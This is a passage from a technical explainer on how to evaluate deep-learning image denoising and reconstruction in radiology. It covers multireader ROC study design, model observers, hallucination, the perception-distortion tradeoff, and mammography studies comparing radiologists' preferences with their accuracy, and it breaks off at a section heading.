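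Using the same cases under both conditions makes the comparison more precise, because a hard case tends to be hard under both, so much of the effect of its difficulty cancels. A study that uses different patients for each condition needs far more of them. Hanley and McNeil calculated that such a study needs 176 healthy and 176 diseased patients per condition, or 704 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90. That figure doesn't account for differences between readers.

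Readers differ in skill, and they also differ in how much a new method helps them. Gallas (2022), in *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*, splits the variance of a difference in AUC into seven terms. With a fixed ratio of diseased to healthy patients, they boil down roughly to

variance ≈ R/(readers) + C/(cases) + E/(readers × cases)

R is how much the true benefit varies from reader to reader, C is the effect of which patients happened to be in the study, and E covers how particular readers respond to particular cases. Adding cases shrinks C and E but not R.

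Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, give an example in which the true change in AUC runs from −0.02 to 0.08 for the middle 95% of readers. The average reader gains 0.03, but some get worse, and the standard deviation between readers is about 0.026. Even if investigators had unlimited cases and could measure each reader's change perfectly, the average of two readers would have a standard error of 0.026/√2, or about 0.018. Because they would have only two values from which to estimate how much readers vary, a 95% confidence interval would have to extend 12.7 estimated standard errors either way instead of the usual two or so. The margin of error would typically be about ±0.23, far too wide to detect a change of 0.03. It would fall to about ±0.03 with five readers and ±0.02 with ten.

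Real sample-size calculations show the same pattern. Hillis and Schartz used data from Carolyn Van Dyke, who had five radiologists look for tears in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, on two kinds of MRI. For a similar study with an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05, they calculated that investigators would need:

| Readers | Cases |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
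| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

If the investigators treat the five readers as the only ones of interest, they need just 126 cases. The conclusion then applies only to those five people, and another hospital's radiologists might respond differently. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for studies that aim to generalise.

The analysis must also allow for the fact that all the AUCs come from the same cases. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published the first widely used method in 1992. For each reader and condition, they left out one case at a time and calculated a "pseudovalue":

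pseudovalue of case k = N × AUC(all N cases) − (N − 1) × AUC(without case k)

The more a case raises the AUC, the higher its pseudovalue. Replacing a single AUC with a pseudovalue for each case lets a standard analysis of variance estimate how much of the variation comes from readers, cases and their combinations. According to *Recent Developments in the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz Procedure for Multireader ROC Study Analysis*, the original procedure was too conservative in testing for differences and lacked a satisfactory theoretical basis, but later work fixed both problems.

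Obuchowski and Rockette took a more direct route in 1995. They modelled the AUC of reader j under condition i as

AUCᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, τᵢ is the effect of the condition, Rⱼ is the reader's general skill, and (τR)ᵢⱼ is how much more or less than average that condition helps that reader. The last term, εᵢⱼ, is the error from using a limited set of cases and from the reader's inconsistency. These errors are correlated, unlike in most statistical models, with separate correlations for the same reader under two conditions, two readers under the same condition, and two readers under different conditions. Hillis and Schartz report that the two methods give equivalent results for a fully crossed study when both use the jackknife. They prefer the Obuchowski–Rockette version because it also works with other designs and its numbers are easier to interpret.

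### Truth, blinding and memory

No statistical method can make up for a bad reference standard. Metz advises that the standard doesn't have to be perfect, but it should be much more reliable than the images under test and independent of them. Independence matters a great deal in studies of image processing. If a panel of experts looked only at the cleaned scans to decide which lesions exist, a lesion that the software had erased would not be on their list. The study would not count that lesion as missed, so the software would look safe.

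A biopsy is independent of the image, but doctors rarely take one from a patient who seems healthy. Leaving out everyone without a biopsy can bias the results (verification bias), so investigators often rely on follow-up for patients who seem healthy. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) counted a mammogram as normal only if the woman had no sign of cancer for at least two more years. When experts have to decide the truth, the FDA advises that they not also be readers in the study, and that investigators explain how they handled disagreements.

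Readers should not know the correct answers, each other's answers or, ideally, which method produced the image. Hiding the method is difficult with DLR, because radiologists can often recognise its smooth texture. A radiologist who likes the new images may be more confident with all of them. AUC partly protects against this bias because it depends only on the order of a reader's ratings, so raising every rating by the same amount leaves it unchanged. It gives no protection if readers search the images less carefully because they like them, but the study should measure that loss of accuracy.

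Readers may also remember a case from an earlier reading, so the FDA recommends a washout period of at least four weeks between readings of the same case. It also describes a crossover design, in which readers see half the cases with method A and half with method B in the first session, then swap in the second. Any practice or tiredness then affects both methods equally.

### Showing that a new method is no worse

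For low-dose CT, a hospital may be satisfied if detection stays about the same while patients receive less radiation. Investigators often support a claim of similar detection by reporting no significant difference, but a small study will usually find no significant difference even if one method is better. In Van Dyke's study, the average AUCs were 0.941 and 0.897, and the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.052). The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.088, so the two methods could have been equally good, or one could have been much better.

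Before starting a non-inferiority study, investigators choose a margin, M, which is the largest loss in AUC they would accept. They conclude that the new method is non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval for the difference in AUC (new minus old) lies above −M. If the estimated difference is −0.01 and the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.02, the new method passes with a margin of 0.05 but fails with a margin of 0.03.

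Hillis and Schartz show that a non-inferiority study with margin M needs about as many readers and cases as an ordinary study designed to detect a difference of M plus the new method's expected advantage. If the two methods are truly equal and M is 0.05, a study like Van Dyke's would need six readers and 170 cases. A smaller margin requires a larger study, which gives the sponsor a reason to choose a generous margin.

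An acceptable average loss can also hide an unacceptable loss for some patients. Suppose a fifth of the diseased patients have only a very small lesion, and cleaning up the scans lowers the chance that a reader ranks such a patient above a normal one from 0.75 to 0.55 but changes nothing for the other patients. The overall AUC falls by only 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, so the method could pass with a margin of 0.05 even though readers can now barely detect the small lesions. The FDA recommends reporting results separately by lesion size and type, but it doesn't expect each subgroup to be large enough for a significance test unless the manufacturer makes a claim about that subgroup. A study can therefore easily miss a loss like this.

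### Objections to AUC

AUC is often criticised for averaging over thresholds nobody would use. In the liver example, almost half of the area (0.388 of 0.825) comes from false-positive rates above 60%. If a screening programme had the same curve and 5 of every 1,000 people had cancer, it would find 2 of the 5 cancers at the strictest threshold and recall about 60 healthy people. At the loosest, it would find nearly all 5 but recall about 600, which no programme could sustain. Two curves can also cross and have the same area, as Hanley and McNeil note, so that one method is better at strict thresholds and the other at loose ones.

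Investigators can calculate a partial area under the ROC curve that covers only realistic false-positive rates, as Boita and colleagues did for mammograms. They can also report sensitivity and specificity for the decisions readers would make in practice. The FDA suggests reporting these alongside an ROC measure, and it wants readers to make the decision by answering an explicit question, such as whether to recall the patient, instead of having it derived from a cut-off on the rating scale. Gallas describes the same approach, in which the reader first decides what to do with the patient and then gives a score. The instructions present the score as a ranking because asking for a probability brings "too much baggage".

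Sensitivity and specificity alone are not enough. If readers are more cautious about calling an unfamiliar kind of image abnormal, sensitivity falls and specificity rises, and the investigators can't tell whether the images are worse or the readers have only moved their threshold. AUC can distinguish the two, so it is sensible to report it alongside sensitivity and specificity. When the measures disagree, the ROC curves usually show why.

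A more serious worry is that people read differently in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues tested this by adding 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. The false-positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but that difference was not significant.

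Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses mainly to low prevalence, which makes people less willing to report what they rarely find. Willis (2012) found signs of a similar effect among junior doctors reading X-rays, whose sensitivity and specificity seemed to change with the prevalence of abnormalities. If only the threshold moves, the AUC should stay the same, and Evans and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not affect it. Under the bell-curve assumption, however, Evans and colleagues' two pairs of error rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may also have been less able to tell cancer from normal tissue during routine work. The gap could be due to chance, since there were only 50 cancers, and the clinic figure pools 14 radiologists with different thresholds, which tends to lower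 d′.

When a study compares two kinds of image, the difference in miss rate matters more than the absolute rate. Readers see both kinds in the same laboratory, so an effect of that setting that is equal for both will not change which kind performs better. But the effect may be unequal. A reader who knows that half the patients are ill may search hard enough to find a faint lesion in a noisy scan, but could miss the same lesion on a busy day in the clinic. A laboratory study would then underestimate the benefit of making the lesion easier to see.

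Testing under clinical conditions would avoid the problem but is rarely practical. At a prevalence of 0.3%, investigators would have to screen about 17,000 women to collect 50 cancers. Evans and colleagues inserted known cases instead, which requires far fewer patients, and they suggest that hospitals could do this routinely to check their own accuracy. They had to invent names and matching records for every case and keep the fictitious patients out of the official reports.

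## Why can a cleaner image carry less information?

Observer studies can show that readers find fewer lesions in a cleaner image, but not why. Researchers look for the reason using model observers. Because these follow a fixed formula, researchers can work out exactly how a change to the image affects their output. They can also run the models on thousands of simulated scans in which they placed every lesion themselves.

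### The ideal observer and the Hotelling observer

The ideal observer makes the best possible use of an image. To decide whether a scan g contains a lesion, it calculates the likelihood ratio

Λ(g) = p(g | lesion) / p(g | no lesion)

The ideal observer rates a scan by dividing the probability of getting exactly that scan from a patient with a lesion by the probability of getting it from a patient without one. *Approximating the Hotelling observer with autoencoder-learned efficient channels* notes that rating scans by this ratio gives the highest possible AUC.

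Calculating the ratio requires the probability of every possible scan, including all the ways in which healthy anatomy varies, and nobody has that for real patients. Researchers therefore approximate the ideal observer with a large neural network, or use the Hotelling observer, which needs much less information. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Among observers that work this way it has the highest detectability, given by

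d′² = Δsᵀ K⁻¹ Δs

Δs is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the average image with the lesion and the average image without it. A denoiser that makes lesions fainter shrinks Δs. The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix K are the variances of individual pixels from scan to scan, and its other entries measure how pairs of pixels vary together, as neighbouring pixels do in blotchy CT noise. The inverse, K⁻¹, gives less weight to patterns that vary a lot. The ᵀ turns the column Δs into a row, so the multiplication produces a single number. That number is large when the lesion changes the image in ways that noise and normal anatomy rarely do. If the variation follows bell curves and is the same with and without the lesion, the Hotelling observer is also the ideal observer.

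People are worse than this at allowing for noise, so researchers also use weaker model observers. *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes two. The non-prewhitening observer uses Δs itself as its weights and ignores K. The channelised Hotelling observer passes the image through a few filters, each responding to detail of a certain size, then applies the Hotelling formula to their outputs. With suitable filters and some added random error, it can imitate human performance.

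### Why processing cannot add information

Processing a fixed set of data cannot raise the ideal observer's performance. Suppose somebody did better with a denoised scan than the ideal observer did with the original. Then an observer with the original could run the same denoiser, copy that person's ratings and also beat the ideal observer. That is impossible, because nobody can beat the ideal observer on the same data. Information theorists call this limit the data-processing inequality.

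Reversible processing, such as doubling the brightness of every pixel, leaves the ideal observer's performance unchanged. Performance can fall when processing turns two different scans into the same image, because the observer can no longer tell which scan the image came from.

The limit is set by the data the processing starts from. A DLR method that works on the raw X-ray measurements might keep information that FBP loses, so even an ideal observer could do better with its images than with FBP images, though not better than with the measurements themselves. The network learns from its training scans what livers generally look like, but the ideal observer already knows this by definition. Training provides no facts about the patient being scanned, which is why Delfino and colleagues warn that AI by itself cannot add patient-specific information to an image.

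### An example with two frequency bands

Processing can still help people, because they don't use all the information in an image. Suppose a lesion appears with strength 1 in each of two frequency bands. The coarse band contains broad changes in brightness and the fine band contains small details. The noise variance is 1 in the coarse band and 4 in the fine band. (In CT, the sharpening filter in FBP amplifies noise most in fine detail.) If the noise in the two bands is independent, K has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so

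d′² = 1²/1 + 1²/4 = 1.25

The ideal observer therefore achieves a d′ of 1.118, or an AUC of 0.785, by giving the fine band a quarter of the weight of the coarse band.

A limited observer, like the non-prewhitening one, weights each band by the strength of the lesion displayed in it and ignores the noise. In the original image this means equal weights. The signals add up to 2 and the noise variances to 5, so d′ is 2/√5, or 0.894. The table shows what happens if software deletes the fine band or halves its amplitude:

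| Processing | Displayed noise variance | Ideal observer's d′ (AUC) | Limited observer's d′ (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.118 (0.785) | 0.894 (0.736) |
| Delete the fine band | 1 | 1.000 (0.760) | 1.000 (0.760) |
| Halve the fine band | 2 | 1.118 (0.785) | 1.118 (0.785) |

Deleting the band destroys information, so the ideal observer does worse. The limited observer does better, because it was giving the noisy band too much weight. Halving the band destroys nothing, since doubling it again would restore the original image. It also reduces the noise variance in that band from 4 to 1, so weighting by the displayed signal is now the best strategy and the limited observer catches up with the ideal one. (An observer who always weighted the bands equally would reach only 1.061, and would need the band cut to a quarter to reach 1.118.)

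Deletion produces a smoother image than halving because it cuts the displayed noise variance by 80% rather than 60%. Anyone choosing by noise alone would therefore pick the method that loses information.

The effect also depends on the lesion. A smaller lesion might have a strength of 0.5 in the coarse band and 2 in the fine band. The ideal observer's d′ is again 1.118, and the limited observer's is 1.054. Deleting the fine band now lowers both to 0.5, and the limited observer's AUC falls from 0.77 to 0.64. The filter removes the same amount of noise in both cases, but it helps the limited observer find the larger lesion and makes the smaller one harder to find.

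Some researchers now try to measure both how much information an image contains and how much of it a particular kind of observer can use. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) measures the usable information with a quantity called V-information, where V is the set of prediction methods available to the observer. Halving the fine band would increase the information the limited observer can use without changing the total.

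### Simulations from 2021 to 2023

Two research groups tested whether neural networks behave like the helpful filter or the harmful one. Li and Zhou's group simulated nuclear-medicine images 64 pixels wide, with a random lumpy background, and added a faint blob at the centre of half of them. The group then trained denoising networks with 3 to 13 layers on 20,000 noisy images and their noise-free originals.

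The networks scored very well on the usual metrics, and deeper ones scored better. The root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE) fell from 75.4 for the noisy images to 13.15 after a three-layer network and 11.45 after a 13-layer one. SSIM rose from 0.366 to 0.937 and 0.954, respectively. But all five model observers detected the blob less well after denoising. The approximate ideal observer and two versions of the Hotelling observer also got worse as the networks got deeper. Depth had little effect on the two weaker observers.

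Li and colleagues traced the loss in a separate experiment with purely linear networks, which are simple enough to follow layer by layer. A Hotelling observer had an AUC of 0.638 on both the noisy images and the output of a three-layer network, but only 0.616 on the output of a 15-layer network. Inside the deeper network, the AUC stayed at 0.638 until the last layer, which lost information about the blob when it merged 32 intermediate images into one.

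Some of the lost information may still have been in the image in a very faint form. The Hotelling observer in that experiment ignored patterns whose variation was below a cutoff, because K⁻¹ is otherwise unstable, and deeper networks pushed more patterns below the cutoff. A more sensitive observer might have recovered some of them, but a radiologist probably wouldn't, because people also have trouble seeing very faint patterns.

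Denoising harmed detection of small blobs most and hardly changed detection of the largest ones. Squared error weights every pixel equally, so training penalises a network much more for damaging a large blob than a small one. Denoising did help in one case, where a shallow neural-network observer performed better after a shallow denoiser, much as the limited observer benefited from deletion.

Zhang, Kelkar and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of deep learning-based image super-resolution on binary signal detection*, studied networks that sharpen low-resolution images. One task was to detect clusters of microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer, in simulated mammogram textures. Sharpening cut the mean squared error from 0.158 to 0.049 and raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio from 50.2 to 55.3 dB. It also improved detection by small neural-network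 observers and by observers trained on 20,000 images or fewer. With 50,000 or more training images, the best observer did no better on the sharpened images than on the originals.

In a second task, observers had to tell a short line from two neighbouring points. Adding layers to the sharpening network, up to about six, steadily improved the performance of a channelised Hotelling observer that imitates human vision, but worsened that of a full Hotelling observer. Deeper networks could therefore appear helpful or harmful depending on which observer a study used.

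The other group studied single-photon emission computed tomography (SPECT), in which a camera detects gamma rays from a radioactive tracer in the patient's body. Yu, Rahman and Jha (2022), in *Investigating the limited performance of a deep-learning-based SPECT denoising approach*, simulated scans at a fifth of the normal gamma-ray count, with signals of five sizes and four contrasts. Denoising nearly halved the RMSE, from 0.056 to 0.030, and raised SSIM from 0.40 to 0.77, but the AUC of a human-like channelised observer fell from 0.805 to 0.665. Denoising did not improve detection for any of the 20 kinds of signal. At the highest contrast, it harmed detection less for larger signals, so the network may have acted as a blurring filter.

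*Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods* (Yu, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) extended the group's work to heart scans. The researchers simulated 4,800 patients with realistic variation in body shape, heart size and tracer uptake. Half had a defect, an area of heart muscle that takes up less tracer than it should. They simulated doses of 5% to 20% of normal and trained a separate network for each dose and type of defect. RMSE and SSIM improved in every case, but the AUC never changed significantly. Some denoised scans had lost a real defect, and others showed a defect in a healthy heart.

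The d′ formula helped to explain this result. Denoising the heart scans reduced the variation in K, which should make defects easier to detect, but it also reduced the contrast of the defects in Δs, and the loss of contrast outweighed the reduction in noise. For example, if a network cuts the noise by 40% and the contrast by 50%, d′ falls by 17%, to 0.5/0.6 of its former value.

Training on squared error can cause such a loss of contrast. Suppose a low-dose scan leaves a 10% chance that a patient's liver contains a metastasis 20 HU darker than its surroundings. The output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possibilities, a spot only 2 HU darker. Its expected squared error is 36, compared with 40 for erasing the spot and 360 for showing it at full contrast. Training therefore penalises erasing the spot only slightly more than leaving it faint, but heavily penalises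 showing it at full contrast.

These studies tested fairly simple networks, and each network in the heart study trained on only 200 pairs of images. Yu and colleagues drew no conclusion about deep-learning denoising in general and said real scans might contain features that help the networks.

### A test on patients' CT scans

A newer study used real scans. Sereda and Jha (2026), in *One Step Is Optimal*, trained denoisers on low-dose abdominal CT scans and inserted artificial lesions into scans from other patients. They tested three network designs with three training methods, repeating each combination three times, for 27 runs in all. Networks that had learned from full-dose scans raised PSNR by about 4 dB. The table shows how denoising with these networks changed the d′ of a channelised Hotelling observer:

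| Lesion contrast | d′ before denoising | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 40 HU | 1.51 | +2.4% |
| 80 HU | 3.03 | +1.6% |
| 160 HU | 6.06 | −6.6% |

At 160 HU, d′ fell in all 27 runs, and the other two training methods lost about 8%. This confirms that PSNR and SSIM can improve on real anatomy while detectability falls. But the loss would make almost no difference in practice, because a d′ of 6.06 and one 6.6% lower both correspond to an AUC above 0.999. The faint lesions matter more because readers could miss them, and denoising slightly improved their detectability. The gain at 40 HU is equivalent to raising the AUC from about 0.857 to 0.863.

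Full-dose scans were only about 2% better than low-dose scans on this task, so denoising had little to recover. Sereda and Jha also placed the lesions in uniform areas of tissue and added them after reconstruction. They found much less harm from denoising than the earlier SPECT results showed, and the harm varies with the scan, the lesion and the network.

### When the scan itself has lost the lesion

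Sometimes the information is missing before any network processes the data. An MRI scanner collects raw data in steps, and hospitals can shorten the scan by skipping some of them. Fourfold acceleration collects roughly a quarter of the data, and eightfold acceleration roughly an eighth.

Li, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods*, trained a neural network to approximate an ideal observer. They used simulated raw data from computer-generated brains, some with a small lesion at a random place in the white matter. The network's performance sets a ceiling for every reconstruction method, and this ceiling was lower at higher acceleration.

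The study also compared a conventional reconstruction with a U-Net, a common type of image-processing network. At eightfold acceleration, SSIM was 0.607 for the conventional images and 0.965 for the U-Net images, which looked far better. But the U-Net did not improve detection at any acceleration, and from fourfold upwards the lesion disappeared from its example images. This was a preliminary study with one network and one kind of lesion. Its method could still save developers a lot of work by showing that a scan is too short for a task before they build anything to reconstruct it.

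Delfino and colleagues added a simulated lesion to a real brain scan. The lesion is visible in both the conventional and the AI reconstruction at fourfold acceleration, but missing from both at eightfold. The eightfold conventional image is so poor that a radiologist would probably notice and be careful, while the AI image still looks good enough for diagnosis. The eightfold AI image also has a lower RMSE than the fourfold conventional image, which shows the lesion.

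The lesion had also vanished from the conventional image, so the AI did not cause the loss, but it did remove the visible signs that the scan contained too little data. This is only one image, though the problem could be common in practice. Radiologists often use noise and artefacts to judge how far to trust a scan, and they lose that information when a network cleans up every scan to the same standard.

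### Training a denoiser for a task

If training on squared error neglects lesions, developers can include lesion detection in the training. Li, Li and Anastasio (2022), in *On the impact of incorporating task-information in learning-based image denoising*, first trained a network in the usual way on simulated low-dose CT images of the lung. They then attached a simple model observer to its output and continued training the last few layers with the loss

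λ × squared error + (1 − λ) × detection error

The detection error measures how badly the observer separates images with a lung nodule from images without one. Training is close to ordinary when λ is near 1 and concentrates on the nodule when λ is near 0.

Lower values of λ improved detection, including by model observers not used in training, but made the images blurrier. With λ at 0.01 and three trainable layers, RMSE rose from 1.34 to 2.11 and SSIM fell from 0.942 to 0.876. Lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.3 gave much of the improvement in detection and left RMSE and SSIM practically the same. The training made the network preserve more of the information already in the original scan, in a form that a simple observer could use.

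The weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose the task in advance. Li and colleagues trained some networks only on nodules in the centre of the image, then tested them on nodules in random positions. These networks detected nodules much less well than networks trained on random positions. Training on random positions and testing on central ones also reduced performance, but by less, since the harder task includes the easier one. Every such mismatch hurt performance, and hurt it more when training had focused more on detection.

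A network trained to preserve lung nodules might blur a broken rib in the same scan. Training on a wide range of findings should reduce the problem, but developers cannot list every finding that might turn up.

The observer can change as well as the task. A network tuned for one observer, such as a simple formula, may not suit a radiologist, who searches an image differently. Shao, Lu and colleagues study mismatches in both task and observer in *Investigating the impact of data consistency in task-informed learned image reconstruction method* (2025). Their network changes only the parts of the image that the measurements leave undetermined, while a conventional calculation determines the rest. *Task-based Regularization in Penalized Least-Squares for Binary Signal Detection Tasks* (2025) extends the idea beyond neural networks by adding a detection term to a classical denoising formula. The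 method preserved the signal well in a preliminary test, which again used only a simple linear observer.

### Hallucination

Reconstruction can also add things that were never there. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) defines a hallucination as meaningful-looking content that the reconstruction method introduces or greatly amplifies and that does not match the real object. Ordinary blur is an error but not a hallucination. Some hallucinations, such as a distorted edge, are obviously wrong, but the more dangerous ones look plausible, and nobody can recognise them without knowing what the real object looks like.

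Some researchers also count the removal of a real feature as a hallucination. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces two images from earlier work, one in which the reconstruction added a groove to the surface of the brain and one in which it removed the evidence of a torn cartilage in the knee. Delfino and colleagues mention a 30-year-old man whose hip falsely appeared to have cartilage damage when neural networks reconstructed his MRI scan.

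Hallucinations are possible because the measurements don't fully determine the image. Suppose a scanner records only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, and the sum is 10. The pixels could be 5 and 5, 2 and 8, or any other pair with that sum. The difference between them lies in the null space of the measurement, which means that changing it doesn't affect the data. A network trained on scans where neighbouring pixels were nearly always equal will output 5 and 5. That is a sensible guess, but if a lesion made the true values 2 and 8, it erases the lesion. A network trained on scans with many lesions might instead invent one.

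Comparing the image with the measurements cannot catch either mistake, because both pairs add up to 10. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) therefore separates errors in the part of the image that the data determine from errors in the part they don't, called the null space. Developers can correct the first kind by forcing the image to agree with the data, but they need to know the true object to correct errors in the null space.

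Nobody knows the true object when the patient is real, so some researchers look for warning signs instead. They generate many reconstructions that fit the same measurements and check where they differ, as *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) describes. In the two-pixel example, some reconstructions might show 5 and 5 and others 2 and 8, so the radiologist would know that the measurements don't determine which values are right. This only works if the method generates enough variety. If the training scans contained no lesions, every reconstruction might show 5 and 5, and their agreement would be misleading.

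Denoisers do not always hallucinate. Sereda and Jha checked lesion-free areas of their CT scans and found no clear increase in lesion-like patterns after denoising. Their networks mostly smoothed the texture.

### The trade-off between realism and accuracy

A network that outputs the average of all plausible images produces a blurry image, which doesn't look like real anatomy. Making the output look real means choosing one of those plausible images, which may be wrong. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this conflict between realism and accuracy is unavoidable when the data leave the true image uncertain.

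They define distortion as the average difference between the output and the true image, by MSE or any other measure. Perceptual quality, in their sense, is how closely the outputs as a group resemble real images as a group. It has nothing to do with whether an output matches its own original. They imagine a perfect judge who sees one image and must say whether it is real or processed. If half the images are real, the judge is right with probability

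½ + ½ d(real, processed)

where d is the total variation distance between the two groups, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if they do not overlap at all. With a distance of 0, the judge can only guess.

Their main result concerns the best realism that any method can achieve at a given level of distortion:

P(D) = the smallest distance from real images, among all methods with average distortion at most D

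A method that has not reached this limit can become both more realistic and more accurate, but once it reaches the limit, it can improve one only by worsening the other. Using a better measure of distortion changes the shape of the tradeoff curve but does not remove the tradeoff.

For squared error there is an exact formula, which Freirich and colleagues found in 2021 and *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates. The lowest possible error at a distance P from real images is

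D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²

for P up to P*. Here D* is the lowest possible error of all, P* is how far the lowest-error images are from real ones, and the distance is of another kind (Wasserstein-2), which measures how much the pixel values would have to change to turn one group into the other.

The liver example shows how this works. Suppose that one patient in ten has a metastasis 20 HU darker than the surrounding liver, and that the scans contain no information about who has it. A network could then do one of three things:

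| Output at the possible site of the lesion | Average squared error | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| A spot 2 HU darker for every patient | 36 | Poor, since no real liver looks like this |
| No spot for any patient | 40 | Each image looks real, but lesions never occur |
| A 20 HU spot for a random tenth of patients | 72 | Perfect |

The lowest error, D*, is 36, and P* is 6, so perfect realism raises the error to 36 + 6² = 72, twice the minimum. Getting halfway there raises it only to 36 + 3² = 45. The AUC is 0.5 in every row because the scans never contained any information about the lesion. Error and realism can therefore both change a great deal without changing how well a radiologist could find it.

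Choosing the most probable image does not solve the problem either. Blau and Michaeli tested this on a set of images in which about one in eleven was blank and the rest were handwritten digits. As they added noise, the most probable image was increasingly often a blank. Because all blanks are identical and every handwritten digit is slightly different, a blank is more probable than any particular digit. In the same way, the most probable image could show a healthy liver when the real one is diseased, because a metastasis can have many sizes and positions and each particular one is improbable.

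Blau and Michaeli point out that accuracy matters more than realism in medical imaging, while other uses may favour realism. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, extended the theory by adding the error rate of a classifier applied to the restored images. They proved that distortion, lack of realism and classification error cannot in general all be minimised at once.

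Raters who see only the processed scan can judge its realism but not its accuracy. Training a network on their ratings therefore favours sharp detail that may be wrong over a blurry average of the possible images. Raters who also see a high-quality reference scan can penalise the errors they notice.

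## Did radiologists' preferences predict their accuracy before deep learning?

In the late 1990s radiologists had to decide how digital mammograms should look. A digital detector records a much wider range of brightness than the eye can take in at once, so software has to display some differences and not others. Pisano, Cole and colleagues (2000), in *Radiologists’ Preferences for Digital Mammographic Display*, asked 12 radiologists to rate eight of the many ways to do this.

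The team processed each digital mammogram in eight ways and printed the results on film. The mammograms came from 28 patients and three makes of scanner. The radiologists hung each print beside a conventional film mammogram of the same breast and scored how well it showed each lesion, from −2 (much worse than film) to +2 (much better). They then scored the whole image for screening. They also had a copy with all the lesions circled and a description of each, including the biopsy result if there was one.

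The raters did not have to find anything, so these were preference ratings, but the raters were unusually well informed. One patient had a cyst just under the skin that was invisible with three of the methods, which lose detail near the skin to gain contrast in dense tissue. Raters could tell that the cyst was missing because they had a copy of the image with it circled.

Radiologists had strong preferences, which depended on the type of lesion. On the Fischer scanner, they preferred all eight kinds of digital image to film for judging masses, but clearly preferred film to two of the eight for judging calcifications. One of those two, peripheral equalisation, evens out the brightness near the edge of the breast. It scored 0.32 above the scanner's overall average for masses and 0.69 below it for calcifications. Preferences also depended on the scanner. For spotting masses in screening, the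 manufacturer Trex's method had the highest score on two scanners and the lowest on the third, made by General Electric (GE).

Sivaramakrishna and colleagues (2000) also found, in a study of digitised film mammograms, that preferences varied with the type of lesion. Their readers mostly chose enhanced images for calcifications and original images for masses.

Pisano and colleagues acknowledge that some of the preference for film was probably habit. In an earlier study, technicians had adjusted digital mammograms to look as much like film as possible, and radiologists preferred the adjusted images to real film. Pisano and colleagues described their own readers' opinions as "educated guesses" about which images would help them perform better. Testing those guesses for all eight methods would have cost too much, so they planned a second study with fewer methods and more patients.

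### The test of accuracy

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Mammography in Patients with Dense Breasts* (Cole, Pisano and colleagues, 2003) used images from 201 women, most of whom were about to have a biopsy. It compared each manufacturer's own processing with two methods from the first study. Histogram-based intensity windowing (HIW) stretches the contrast within a single range of brightness chosen for the whole image, while contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE) adjusts contrast separately in each region. Eighteen readers marked suspicious areas and rated how likely each was to be cancer.

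Cole and colleagues found no significant effect of processing on AUC, sensitivity or specificity for any of the three scanners. On the GE scanner, the average AUCs were within 0.005 of each other. CLAHE had the lowest AUC on the other two scanners. Its AUC was 0.615 on the Fischer scanner, compared with 0.673 for the manufacturer's method, and 0.693 on the Lorad scanner, compared with 0.763 for HIW.

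These gaps are large enough to matter to patients, but the study could not reliably detect them. Each method had its own six readers, so a difference between methods could also come from differences between readers. Cole and colleagues tried to adjust for this using each reader's accuracy on film mammograms from other patients. Based on the published standard errors, a simple 95% confidence interval would exclude zero only if two methods differed by more than about 0.06 on the Fischer and Lorad scanners, or 0.09 on the GE scanner. The gap on the Lorad scanner is just above that threshold, but the study used a stricter one because it ran several tests. Cole and colleagues concluded that processing did not influence accuracy, though they said the study may have lacked power.

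Many of the cancers may also have been too easy or too hard for processing to matter. All 18 readers rated one large spiky mass as probably or definitely malignant, whichever processing method was used. Another cancer was about as dense as the tissue around it, and 17 of the 18 readers missed it or thought it unimportant.

HIW and CLAHE are the only two methods that were certainly in both studies, and the Fischer and GE scanners were in both as well. This allows a rough comparison of preference with accuracy:

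| Scanner and lesion | Preference, HIW | Preference, CLAHE | AUC, HIW | AUC, CLAHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer, masses | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.678 | 0.649 |
| Fischer, calcifications | 0.03 | −0.31 | 0.635 | 0.581 |
| GE, masses | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.659 | 0.618 |
| GE, calcifications | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.556 | 0.604 |

Preference scores are relative to the average for that scanner. The preferred method had the higher AUC in two of the four rows, as often as expected by chance. But every AUC difference in the table is small enough to be due to chance, so we can't tell from this comparison whether preference predicts accuracy. Radiologists disliked peripheral equalisation for calcifications on all three scanners, but Cole and colleagues did not test whether they would have missed more calcifications with it, which would have been the most informative comparison.

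### Processing that changed detection

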